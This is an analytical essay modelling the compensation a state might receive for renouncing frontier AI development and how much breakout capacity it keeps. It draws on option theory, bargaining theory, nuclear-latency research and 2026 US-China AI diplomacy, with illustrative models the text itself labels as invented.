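# How much breakout capacity a state keeps, and what it is paid, when it renounces frontier AI

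## What a state gives up when it renounces frontier AI, and what it can keep

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building their successors. Only a few countries have companies that do this work. It may bring large economic and military advantages but also serious dangers, so some researchers have proposed that states agree to limit or stop it. One way to get a state to stop is to pay it. But a state that stops will usually keep some of what it would need to start again, and how much it keeps affects both the payment it should expect and how much its promise to stop is worth.

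Suppose a country has one laboratory that trains frontier models, with 60,000 advanced chips and 500 engineers. Its government signs an agreement with several richer states. The laboratory stops training new frontier models and ships 50,000 of the chips abroad. The other 10,000 stay to run existing models for hospitals, banks and the weather service, and most of the engineers stay to keep those models working. In return, the richer states pay the country a yearly sum and let its firms use the richer states' best models. The country has given up frontier AI but still has 10,000 chips and several hundred people who have built frontier models.

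*Renunciation* is a promise not to develop frontier AI, made in return for benefits. The *renouncing state* makes the promise, and the *payers* are the states that provide the benefits and rely on the promise. The payers may well be the renouncing state's rivals. *Compensation* is whatever they provide, such as money, chips or access to models. *Latency* is the capacity the renouncing state keeps, while complying, to resume its programme. The term comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where it describes countries that could build a bomb but have not.

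*Breakout* is resuming the programme, openly or in secret, to reach the forbidden capability. *Breakout time* is the number of months from the start of a breakout until the state reaches that capability. A longer breakout time means less latency.

Payers care about breakout time because they need time to detect a breakout and respond to it. Breakout time is counted from the start of the breakout, whether or not anyone has noticed. If a breakout takes twelve months, and the payers need five months to respond effectively once they know of it, such as by cutting off chip supplies or restarting a programme of their own, they have seven months to detect the breach. This period is the *response window*. If their response took fourteen months, the window would be negative, and even detection on the first day would come too late.

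More latency should lower the price. The least the renouncing state would accept (its floor price) falls because it gives up less, and the most the payers would give (their ceiling price) falls because the promise protects them less. Even when the ceiling is above the floor, the deal can fail because one party would later gain by breaking it, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*. The renouncing state may take the money and resume frontier AI work, or the payers may stop paying once the 50,000 chips have left the country.

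### Renunciation as the loss of an option

A state that renounces frontier AI gives up the right to develop it later, which economists call an option. The option is valuable because the future is uncertain, and its holder can wait to see how things turn out and act only if it is worthwhile. Valuing a renunciation by what the state was about to build will therefore usually give too low a figure.

In a hypothetical example, a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that new frontier models will be worth $100 billion to the country in two years, and a 70 per cent chance that they will add nothing. Building them would cost $40 billion. Committing to build today would not be worthwhile, because the expected benefit is only $30 billion. But if the government waits two years and builds only in the good case, it has a 30 per cent chance of gaining $60 billion, which is worth $18 billion on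 average, ignoring interest. Even a government with no current plan to build would therefore lose an option worth $18 billion if it renounced frontier AI permanently and kept nothing.

Greater uncertainty increases the loss. A 20 per cent chance of $150 billion has the same expected benefit of $30 billion, but the option is now worth $22 billion because the good case is better and the government can still decline to go ahead in the bad case at no cost.

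Latency preserves part of this value. Under the first set of numbers, if the state keeps its 10,000 chips and its engineers, restarting would add $10 billion to the cost of building, and arriving late would reduce the benefit by $20 billion. In the good case the state would net $30 billion instead of $60 billion, so the option it keeps is worth $9 billion on average, half of what it was worth before.

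How much a state loses by arriving late is probably the most contestable number in this calculation. If frontier AI develops like an ordinary industry, a latecomer can still collect most of the benefit, and a state that keeps its engineers and some chips has lost rather little. It loses much more if the first country to reach some capability gains a lasting lead. Once delay pushes the benefit below $50 billion, a restart no longer covers its cost, and the chips are worth no more to the state than their value in civilian use. Two governments with identical laboratories could therefore disagree in good faith about how much they would lose under the same agreement.

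Unlike the holder of an ordinary financial option, the renouncing state has promised not to exercise its option to resume. Unless the agreement has an exit clause or an end date, the state can resume only by breaking that promise, and it would then lose the remaining payments. If those are worth $12 billion, a restart in the good case nets $18 billion instead of $30 billion. If they are worth more than $30 billion, a restart loses money even in the good case. Payments spread over years therefore help enforce the agreement, which a lump sum paid at signing cannot do.

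### How chips set one part of breakout time

Nobody has an agreed method for measuring breakout time in AI. One component of it, though, is a matter of arithmetic. Training a model consists of an enormous number of simple calculations. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP, and the total measures the size of a training run. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed. In a large training run chips never reach full speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of full speed that they do reach is their utilisation. The time for a run is then:

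seconds = training FLOP ÷ (chips × 10¹⁵ × utilisation)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was its largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025. If the 10,000 chips in the example are H100-equivalents and run at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, so a run of that size would take them 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

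All 60,000 chips together would have finished the same run in eight months, so shipping 50,000 of them abroad added about forty months to this part of the state's breakout time. Payers who need a year to respond would have had no response window before the shipment. They now have a window of three years, at least as far as the chips are concerned.

The time required rises in proportion to the size of the run and falls in proportion to utilisation. A run ten times the size would take forty years, and the original run at 30 per cent utilisation would take more than five. Grok 4 is more than a year old and developers have released stronger models since, so a state that wanted to match the best systems of December 2026 might well need a larger run.

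The formula leaves out several things, some of which would slow a breakout. It counts only the final training run, but laboratories also use computing power on trial runs and failed runs. It assumes that all 10,000 chips sit in one well-connected cluster, but in the example hospitals and banks are using them, so somebody would have to withdraw them from that work and perhaps explain why. It also assumes a supply of training data and a staff that knows how to keep thousands of chips working on one problem for months. That knowledge fades if the engineers leave or work on other things for years.

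Other omissions would make a breakout faster, and these should worry the payers more. A state that has kept its last frontier model need not start from scratch, and it can add chips after training begins. Suppose it starts training on its 10,000 chips while it builds a new data centre, which brings 50,000 more into use after twelve months. About a quarter of the run is complete by then, and all 60,000 chips together can finish the rest in six months, so the breakout takes eighteen months instead of forty-eight. In that case the number of chips in the country on signing day matters less than how quickly the state can buy or smuggle more, build data centres and find the electricity. Chips that it rents abroad also count, for as long as their owners let it use them.

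Better algorithms have perhaps the largest effect. Suppose that they cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that the state keeps its promise for two years and adds no chips. If the new methods reach the state, the run that would have taken it four years on signing day would now take a little over five months, which is less than all 60,000 chips would have needed at the start. Its breakout capacity would have grown about ninefold without any violation. The new methods could come from its own engineers or from published research in countries that never stopped.

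That calculation treats the forbidden capability as a fixed level, for example anything as good as Grok 4. If the agreement instead forbids matching the current frontier, the forbidden level rises as other countries continue to build. With frontier training runs growing fourfold a year, the same 10,000 chips would need more than sixty years to match the largest run made two years after signing. Inspectors who count the chips therefore cannot calculate a breakout time unless the agreement states which of the two it forbids.

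### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No government has yet paid another to renounce frontier AI, so the bargain described above remains hypothetical. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, agreed only to a communication channel for serious incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". The next meeting was due by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither arrangement limits chips or training runs, or involves compensation.

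The first session had already taken place that month. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry, which described the session as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA had modest expectations for later talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thought a likely reason for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Before such warnings could work, he said, both governments would have to require their companies to report these incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, since China trails but is near enough to believe it can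 catch up. A government that believes this places a high value on its option to continue developing frontier AI, and would want a great deal in exchange for giving it up.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue between the United States and China due in November took place, and no result from it has been confirmed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two governments would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, the site of the Asia-Pacific summit. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, his aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date of the dialogue as 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article dated 24 November, still described it as upcoming.

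The leaders' own meeting produced a little more. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both governments honour it fully, it restricts only how they use AI in war, so they remain free to build whatever AI they like.

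Meanwhile the United States was trying to lengthen China's path to the frontier without China's consent. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department published rules restricting Chinese remote access to high-end chips in overseas data centres. A count of chips inside a country misses this rented capacity. The two countries do have a bargain over technology, their 2025 trade truce. Under it, Washington holds off new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. China's AI programme is not part of the exchange. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

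## A worked bargain: how compensation changes with breakout time

There are no past prices for renouncing frontier AI, but a small model can show how the price would change with the agreed breakout time. The model below is invented for illustration, and its inputs are round numbers not based on measurements. Values are in billions of dollars, and each price covers the whole life of the agreement.

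### The floor price

Let T be the breakout time in months, and let V be the value to the renouncing state of its full option, meaning the freedom to develop frontier AI with no delay at all. Delay erodes that value at a monthly rate a. A state that could break out in T months therefore keeps an option worth Ve^(−aT), where e is the constant 2.718 that appears in formulas for steady growth and decay. The least it should accept is the part it has lost:

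floor price = V(1 − e^(−aT))

If V = 100 and a = 0.03, each month of delay destroys about 3 per cent of the remaining value. A state with a breakout time of six months loses 16 of the 100. With a breakout time of 23 months it loses half, and a state that keeps no breakout capacity loses all of it.

Economists developed this way of thinking for factories and mines, and *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) is a short introduction. In an example from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), a factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, building today is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. An owner who promised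 never to build should therefore ask for at least $386.

If the owner is forced to wait one year longer than that, the same profit arrives a year later, so the option is worth $351. Every further year of delay takes off another eleventh. The value decays exponentially, as in the floor formula, but at only about 0.8 per cent a month. The 3 per cent assumed for frontier AI comes to 30 per cent a year, which is far more than interest can explain, so only rivalry could justify it. Pindyck notes that a firm sometimes has to invest quickly to pre-empt its competitors, and a government that expects the first country to gain a lasting lead in AI is in the same position. A government that expects AI to develop like an ordinary industry should use a rate closer to 0.8 per cent, which would lower its floor price for a breakout time of 26 months from 54 to 19.

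In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1985) dealt with delay more directly by modelling a project that pays nothing until it is complete and that the firm can build only at a limited speed. Solving the model for different speeds shows what the firm would pay to build faster. The same calculation gives the floor price, which is what a state would need to be paid to agree to be slower.

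The formula counts the capacity the state keeps at full value, which is generous because the state has promised not to use it. If the state counted it at 80 per cent of that value, the floor at 26 months would rise from 54 to 63.

### The ceiling price

W is what effective restraint would be worth to the payers. Suppose that their inspectors and intelligence services discover a breakout at a steady rate of m a month, and that the payers then need L months to respond. The response window is T − L months long, and the chance of a discovery within it is 1 − e^(−m(T−L)). The most the payers would give is W multiplied by that chance:

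ceiling price = W(1 − e^(−m(T−L))) if T is greater than L, and otherwise zero

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same expression for the chance of catching a breakout, in a game where the countries also pay for the monitoring.

If W = 150, m = 0.10 and L = 2, the average wait for a discovery is ten months. With a breakout time of twelve months, the window is also ten months, so the payers have a 63 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time, and the ceiling price is 95.

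The formula simplifies by assuming that the payers lose the deal's entire value if they miss a breakout and lose nothing if they catch it in time. It also assumes a constant discovery rate, although a breakout is probably hardest to notice in its first weeks, when the state is only moving engineers between offices. A rate that started low and rose later would reduce the ceiling most at short breakout times.

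The surplus is the ceiling less the floor. It measures how much the two sides together gain from the deal.

| Breakout time T (months) | Floor price | Ceiling price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 49 | 33 |
| 12 | 30 | 95 | 65 |
| 26 | 54 | 136 | 82 |
| 60 | 83 | 150 | 66 |
| Complete dismantlement | 100 | 150 | 50 |

The 60-month row appears to be off by one because of rounding. If breakout time is less than about two and a half months, the floor is above the ceiling and no bargain is possible, because the payers would have almost no time to discover anything.

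Complete dismantlement means a breakout time so long that the state will never develop frontier AI. This is an idealisation, because no agreement can make several hundred engineers forget what they know.

### Why the last capacity costs more than it is worth

The surplus is largest where one more month of breakout time adds as much to the floor as to the ceiling. That month adds Wme^(−m(T−L)) to the ceiling and Vae^(−aT) to the floor. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the best breakout time:

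T* = [ln(Wm/Va) + mL] / (m − a)

Here Wm/Va is 15/3, or 5, whose natural logarithm is 1.61. Adding mL, which is 0.2, and dividing by 0.07 gives about 26 months.

At a breakout time of six months, another month is worth 10 to the payers and costs the state 2.5, so both can gain if the state gives up more capacity for more money. At 26 months, both figures are about 1.4. At 60 months, another month still costs the state 0.5 but is worth only 0.05 to the payers, who would almost certainly discover a breakout in time anyway.

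Suppose the payers insist on complete dismantlement instead of accepting a breakout time of 26 months. At 26 months they would already have a 91 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time, and making that a certainty is worth 14 to them. The state would lose the remaining 46 of its option's value, so no payment for moving from 26 months to complete dismantlement could leave both sides better off.

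Any breakout time between 20 and 35 months gives a surplus within 3 of the maximum, so negotiators have some flexibility in choosing it. However, the floor price rises from 45 to 65 over the same range, so they would still need to adjust the compensation to match the breakout time they choose.

Letting the state keep some capacity can also make a deal possible when requiring dismantlement would prevent one. If effective restraint were worth only 90 to the payers, they would not pay the 100 that the state would want for giving up everything, so insisting on dismantlement would leave them with no deal. But at a breakout time of 19 months, the payers' ceiling would be 73 and the state's floor 43, leaving a surplus of 30.

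### Upkeep and the temptation to restart

The two formulas leave out the cost of holding idle capacity. Pindyck describes work by Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz on copper mines, which owners can close temporarily when copper prices are low. A closed mine may flood or cave in unless the owner pays to maintain it, and reopening it is also expensive. Closing it permanently saves the maintenance cost, but the owner must then pay to restore the land.

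An idle AI laboratory has similar expenses, since engineers must be paid and stored chips become obsolete. If hospitals and banks are using the chips, that work may pay for most of the upkeep. In the model, a breakout time of 26 months is worth 32 more than complete dismantlement. Dismantlement would therefore be better only if keeping the capacity cost more than 32 over the life of the agreement, whether the state or the payers bore that cost.

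Research on mothballing also bears on how tempted the state would be to restart. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) describes a model by the economist Avinash Dixit in which a firm can run its plant or mothball it, and pays each time it switches. In one example, production costs 20 a year and each switch costs 144. The idle firm restarts only when the price of its product reaches about 32. If each switch costs only 1, it restarts at about 21. When switching is expensive, the firm stays idle even at prices well above its running costs, because the price might fall again after it has paid to restart.

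A state that can restart cheaply should likewise respond to a smaller temptation, and so should one that can build quickly. Majd and Pindyck found that the more slowly a firm can build, the more valuable the finished project has to be before construction is worthwhile. Removing capacity therefore gives the payers longer to discover a breakout and also makes the state less likely to attempt one. The ceiling formula counts only the extra time for discovery. If it counted both effects, the best breakout time would probably be somewhat longer than 26 months.

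The first steps of a breakout may be an exception. In a variation on the factory example, Pindyck lets the owner spend $50 on research that shows whether the price will rise or fall. The factory now costs $1,200 and would lose money on average, but the research is worth buying because the owner will build only if it shows that the price will rise. A renouncing state might have the same reason for running small secret experiments to find out what the forbidden models would be worth, even if it has not decided to finish the breakout.

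### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others at their original values. The last column gives the surplus under complete dismantlement, for comparison.

| Input changed | Best breakout time (months) | Floor | Ceiling | Surplus | Surplus if the state dismantles everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 54 | 136 | 82 | 50 |
| Detection rate m halved to 0.05 | 51 | 78 | 137 | 59 | 50 |
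| Detection rate m doubled to 0.20 | 16 | 38 | 141 | 103 | 50 |
| Response delay L raised to 6 months | 32 | 61 | 138 | 77 | 50 |
| Erosion rate a halved to 0.015 | 29 | 36 | 140 | 105 | 50 |
| Erosion rate a doubled to 0.06 | 28 | 81 | 139 | 57 | 50 |
| Value to payers W doubled to 300 | 36 | 66 | 290 | 224 | 200 |
| Value to the state V doubled to 200 | 16 | 76 | 113 | 37 | −50 |

The detection rate has the largest effect on the best breakout time. Halving it raises the best breakout time from 26 months to 51, because the payers need a much longer window. The state then has to give up more, so its floor price rises from 54 to 78. Better inspection is a substitute for dismantlement. Doubling the detection rate reduces the best breakout time to 16 months and adds about 20 to the surplus. The two sides could therefore spend up to 20 on better inspection and still gain, if that includes whatever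 the renouncing state loses by letting foreigners inspect its data centres.

A slower response has a smaller effect. Each extra month of response delay adds m/(m − a) months to the best breakout time, or about 1.4 months here. If a payer government took six months to agree on sanctions instead of two, it would need nearly six more months of breakout time to make up for the delay, and the state would want to be paid 7 more in return.

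The erosion rate hardly changes the best breakout time, because two effects nearly cancel. At a higher rate, the state loses more in the first year or two of delay, which is a reason to leave it a shorter breakout time. But it then has less left to lose from further delay, which is a reason to ask for a longer one. The floor price, however, rises from 36 to 81 as the erosion rate goes from 1.5 to 6 per cent a month.

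These results depend on the payers' chance of discovering a breakout rising faster with breakout time than the state's option decays. When m is below a, the formula for T* no longer gives a maximum, and no intermediate breakout time is best. Suppose m is only 0.02, so inspectors take fifty months on average to find a breakout. At twelve months the floor is 30 and the ceiling is 27, so there is no deal. The surplus is 3 at 26 months, 20 at 60 months and 50 under complete dismantlement. Under a partial renunciation, the state loses most of what it has to lose within the first few years of breakout time, while the payers gain little protection until the breakout time is very long.

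With inspection that poor, the only sensible deal is complete dismantlement, and it is worth making only if restraint is worth more to the payers than the full option is worth to the state. Payers therefore have a reasonable argument for demanding complete dismantlement when they cannot inspect well, but little reason to demand it when they have good inspectors.

### Doubts about payment

So far the renouncing state has expected the payers to pay in full. Suppose instead that it expects only 70 per cent of the money to arrive, perhaps because governments change and a later parliament may refuse to pay. To receive 54 on average, it must be promised 54/0.7, so its floor at 26 months rises from 54 to 77. Payers who fully intend to pay still have a ceiling of 136, so the gap between floor and ceiling shrinks from 82 to 59.

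The effect on complete dismantlement is far larger. The state would now want a promise of 143, only 7 below the payers' ceiling of 150. If it expected less than 67 per cent of the money to arrive, no price for dismantlement would be acceptable to both sides. A bargain that left it a breakout time of 26 months would remain possible until the expected share fell below 40 per cent.

Doubts about payment also shorten the best breakout time, from 26 months to about 21. Retained capacity is worth the same to the state whether or not the payers keep their word, so a state that distrusts them will prefer to take more of its compensation as capacity.

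The doubt does harm because the two sides expect different payments. If the payers also expected to pay only 70 per cent, they would be willing to promise proportionally more, and the doubt would do no harm. Honest payers who cannot prove their honesty lose the most. They could put money into an account abroad before the state gives anything up, which would bring the floor back towards 54.

### Latency before the deal and latency after it

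Latency that a state has before a deal can raise the deal's price, because it increases what the state could do if the talks failed, and so increases V. The price can fall if the state keeps some latency after the deal, because it has then given up less.

A second state might have a full option worth 200, perhaps because it has more chips, better engineers and a large power station nearing completion. For a breakout time of 26 months, the original state would want at least 54 and the second at least 108. Because capacity is worth more in the second state, the best deal leaves more of it in place. The best breakout time falls to 16 months and the floor price is 76, so the better-equipped state receives more money than the original state and also keeps more capacity. If it kept enough to break out in six months, its floor price would fall to 33.

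The floor formula also assumes that, without a deal, the state could have the forbidden capability immediately, which most states could not. If a state was already twelve months from the capability when talks began, its option would be worth 70. A deal that moved it to 26 months would reduce that value to 46, so the state would want only 24 in compensation.

Breakout time may also change after signing. Suppose the two sides agree on 26 months and a price of 95, halfway between the floor and the ceiling. Better algorithms then reduce the breakout time to twelve months without any violation. The promise is now worth just under 95 to the payers, so they no longer gain from the deal. If algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, as in the earlier chip calculation, and if training were the whole of breakout time, the drop from 26 months to twelve would take eight or nine months.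 An agreement meant to last for years would need a price that falls with breakout time, or a rule requiring the state to ship out more chips as breakout time falls.

### Dividing the surplus

The floor and the ceiling do not determine the price. At a breakout time of 26 months, any price between 54 and 136 leaves both sides better off than having no deal. If s is the share of the surplus that goes to the renouncing state, the price is:

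price = floor price + s × (ceiling price − floor price)

With an equal split, s is one half and the price is about 95. The state receives 41 more than it needed, and the payers spend 41 less than the promise is worth to them. If the payers could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they might get the promise for little more than 54. If several groups of rich countries competed for the promise, the state might get nearly 136.

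Under an equal split of the surplus, the payers would pay 125 for complete dismantlement, which is worth 150 to them, and so gain 25. They would gain 41 from the deal that leaves the state a breakout time of 26 months, so they have a selfish reason to leave some capacity in place. The same is true of any fixed division of the surplus, because each side then gains most when the total surplus is largest. It can fail when the side seeking the promise is spending someone else's money.

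The renouncing state gains by exaggerating the value of its option. Suppose the option is worth 100 but the state persuades the payers that it is worth 200. They would then propose a breakout time of 16 months, and an equal split of the surplus they believe exists would give a price of 94. The state's true floor for that deal is 38, so it gains 56 instead of the 41 it would have gained by being honest. The payers can gain in much the same way by understating what restraint is worth to them. If both sides misstate their values enough, the claimed floor will be above the claimed ceiling, and they may walk away from a deal that would have benefited both.

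### Inputs that nobody can yet measure

Pindyck points out that an analyst valuing a copper mine or an oilfield can use spot and futures markets to estimate how uncertain the future price is. No market trades the future value of frontier AI to a country, so V cannot be estimated this way. The value of restraint to the payers, W, is even harder to estimate, because it includes their judgement of how dangerous another country's AI would be. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he treats the cost of monitoring as a chosen input too.

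The erosion rate a depends on how much a latecomer loses, which is unsettled. The detection rate m would have to come from experience with inspections, but nobody has ever inspected a country for a forbidden training run. Chip counts are only part of what is needed to estimate the breakout time T. The response delay L is probably the easiest to estimate because the payers can rehearse their response and time it, although a rehearsal will not reproduce the political argument over whether the evidence is good enough.

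The best breakout time is more sensitive to errors in the detection rate, m, than to errors in the ratio of W to V. V and W affect it only through their ratio, so doubling both would leave it unchanged. Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two moves the best breakout time by ten months. Halving the detection rate moves it by 25 months, and the effect becomes extreme as m approaches a. Gan gives an example in which monitoring is just sufficient to deter cheating, with a discovery rate of 0.0319 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. With that rate and the other inputs unchanged, the best breakout time here would be about 23 years, which is close to complete dismantlement. The two governments would probably dispute V, W and m, but they could do most to settle m before signing, by letting inspectors try to find a mock violation.

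## Why the two sides value the same capacity differently

A price between the floor and the ceiling gives both sides a reason to sign, but it does not guarantee that either will want to keep its word a few years later. Political scientists studied this problem to explain wars. War is destructive, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states may still fail to settle. They may have private information and a motive to lie about it, or they may see a good bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it, since no authority above them can enforce it. The second reason, called the commitment problem, can arise even when neither side has secrets.

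One of his examples is the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more. It might have tolerated giving them up if it could have been sure he would stop there.

### When a concession changes the balance of power

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that such a bargain fails if power is about to shift by more than the surplus from agreeing. This surplus is the difference between the total the sides could share in peace and the sum of what each could secure by breaking off talks and fighting. It exists because fighting is destructive.

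Suppose a renouncing state and its payers have benefits worth $100 billion to divide, and a breakdown, with sanctions, sabotage and a race to build, would destroy $20 billion of them. If the two sides are equally strong, each could secure $40 billion by breaking off today. But the state has kept enough breakout capacity to get ahead in secret, after which it could break off and secure 80 per cent of the remaining $80 billion, or $64 billion. It would then accept no less than that in a deal, leaving the payers at most $36 billion, so they do better by breaking off now. Both sides would prefer an even split of the $100 billion to a breakdown now, but the state cannot bind itself to accept $50 billion once it is ahead. If getting ahead would raise its share only to 70 per cent, the payers could still get $44 billion and the bargain could survive.

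The same arithmetic can leave the renouncing state worse off. If shipping its chips abroad raised the payers' share in a breakdown to 80 per cent, they could cut their payments until the state had only 36, less than it could have secured by keeping them. Latency thus makes the payers' promise more reliable but the state's less so.

Patience makes cooperation harder here, although it often helps states cooperate. A patient payer gives more weight to the years in which it would be the weaker party, so it has more reason to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular adds to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

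Making concessions in small steps can help avoid war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. They never fight if each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly, but they may fight if one transfer, such as a mountain pass, changes it suddenly. Powell adds that if fighting always destroys a fixed share of the benefits, the jump has to be fairly large to cause a war.

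This is an argument for shipping chips in stages, but equal shipments would not lengthen the training run equally. In the earlier example, shipping the first 5,000 of the state's 60,000 chips would lengthen the run by less than a month. Shipping the last 5,000, which takes the state from 15,000 chips to 10,000, would lengthen it by sixteen months. To add four months at each of ten stages, the state would have to ship 20,000 chips at the first stage and only about 900 at the last. And if some dangerous capability appears suddenly once a training run is large enough, no shipping schedule can remove that jump.

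### Sources of disagreement

Two governments can value the same chips very differently. This helps them if they can trade something that one side values more than the other does. Disagreements about facts or trust mostly make a deal harder to reach.

A state values its breakout capacity according to what it expects to do with it, while a rival tends to think about the worst the state could do. A government that sees only a 2 per cent chance of ever restarting frontier AI development will not put much value on being able to. If the payers assume a 20 per cent chance of a restart and a loss of 500 if it happens, their expected loss is 100. The state should therefore be willing to sell its chips for a modest sum, and the payers should be glad to buy them.

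A state cannot sell what its 500 engineers know, however. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024), the American nonproliferation specialist Christopher Ford similarly argues that some nuclear latency will always exist because nobody can erase the know-how from human minds. If the payers assume the worst about the engineers, the most they will pay falls, and the state can offer nothing to raise it again. Ford also notes that governments judge latency by who holds it. They worry little about Germany's share in a uranium enrichment company but a great deal about Iran's programme. Two states with identical laboratories could therefore get very different offers.

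The state also knows more than the payers about its own capacity and intentions. If it has only the 10,000 chips it declared, the training run in the earlier example would take four years. With another 20,000 hidden, it would take sixteen months. An honest declaration does not show which is true, because a state with hidden chips would declare the same number. In Fearon's basic model, a statement has no effect on what the other side demands if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. The state may also have made itself less credible during the talks, since it gains by making its programme look formidable before signing and what is left look feeble afterwards. This difference in knowledge only blocks agreement. Inspectors can reduce it by counting chips, but they cannot verify the state's intentions.

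Civilian uses are easier to bargain over. Suppose the 10,000 chips that serve hospitals and banks are worth 2 a year to the state, and the payers could supply the same computing from their own data centres at a cost of 1. Removing the chips and providing the service would then cost the payers less than compensating the state for losing it. But the state's hospitals would depend on the payers, who could cut them off in a dispute.

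Civilian use also provides cover for a breakout, which the payers will dislike. But Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, finds an advantage in such cover. Backing down in public hurts leaders politically, so a state is more likely to return to compliance if it can deny that it ever broke the rules. If inspectors suspected a government of training a forbidden model, it could stop the training and say that the model was for weather forecasting.

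Each payer values the promise according to how quickly it can respond to a breach. The same breakout time can leave a fast payer most of a year to detect a breach but leave a slow payer too little time to respond, even though the renouncing state gives up the same capacity in either case. If both are involved, the fast payer can pay more or agree to respond on the slow one's behalf. A slow payer on its own would have to respond faster or ask the state to give up more capacity.

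Governments also differ in how far ahead they look. One that faces an election in two years might prefer receiving 22 at once to receiving 3 a year for ten years. A payer that can borrow at 3 per cent would also prefer to pay the 22 at once, since the ten payments are worth nearly 26 today. Paying early benefits both, but it leaves no later payments to discourage the state from restarting.

Finally, the state may see its remaining chips as insurance against non-payment, while the payers see them as a threat. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, citing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya (CNAS 2019). A government that knows this history may keep some chips without planning to cheat. But the chips protect the state only because it could use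 them to restart frontier AI development, so keeping more of them also increases the payers' risk. A better solution is a different kind of insurance, such as money that a third country holds and releases to the state if the payers default, because haggling over the number of chips will not resolve the conflict.

### Volpe's dilemma of threat and assurance

A state can also use latency to obtain a deal in the first place. The political scientist Tristan Volpe studied governments that offered to limit their nuclear programmes in exchange for concessions from the United States, such as military aid or defence commitments. In *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017), he argues that these governments have to convince Washington both that they might build a bomb if it refuses and that they will not if it agrees. As a programme advances, the threat becomes more believable and the promise less so.

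Volpe concludes that a state bargains best from a middle position. With too little latency, nobody takes its threat seriously, and with too much, it has to make large sacrifices before anyone believes its promise not to build a bomb. He finds that the best position begins when a state can first produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Progress beyond that position brings diminishing returns. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) adds that mature programmes are hard to redirect from their existing path.

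His evidence comes from historical studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea. The same threshold mattered in all three, which is more interesting because the countries were very different. Still, three cases cannot show precisely where the returns begin to diminish, and the countries sought such different concessions that it is hard to compare their value.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to that threshold might be the point at which a state can first train a model close to the frontier without foreign help, but nobody has tested this. The middle position might also be less stable than in the nuclear case. Better algorithms could move a state past it in a year or two without any decision by its government, and a promise that was convincing at signing might by then be less so.

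### Paying for restraint year after year

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models why such payments might continue. Two states bargain repeatedly with no fixed end. One can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would strengthen its position in later rounds, and the other can attack to prevent it. If the threat of attack is credible or building costs too much, the first state does not build and gets nothing for refraining. Otherwise, the second state offers concessions immediately and the first accepts them.

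In this middle case, suppose two states share benefits of 100 a year. One gets 30 now and would get 50 if it had frontier AI, but building it would cost the equivalent of 8 a year, leaving it with 42. If its rival pays it 12 a year to refrain, the state still ends up with 42, and the rival keeps 58 instead of 50. The rival's gain of 8 is what the state would have spent on building. If the rival stops paying, the state builds and the rival is left with 50, so the rival has a reason to keep paying even though no court can force it to.

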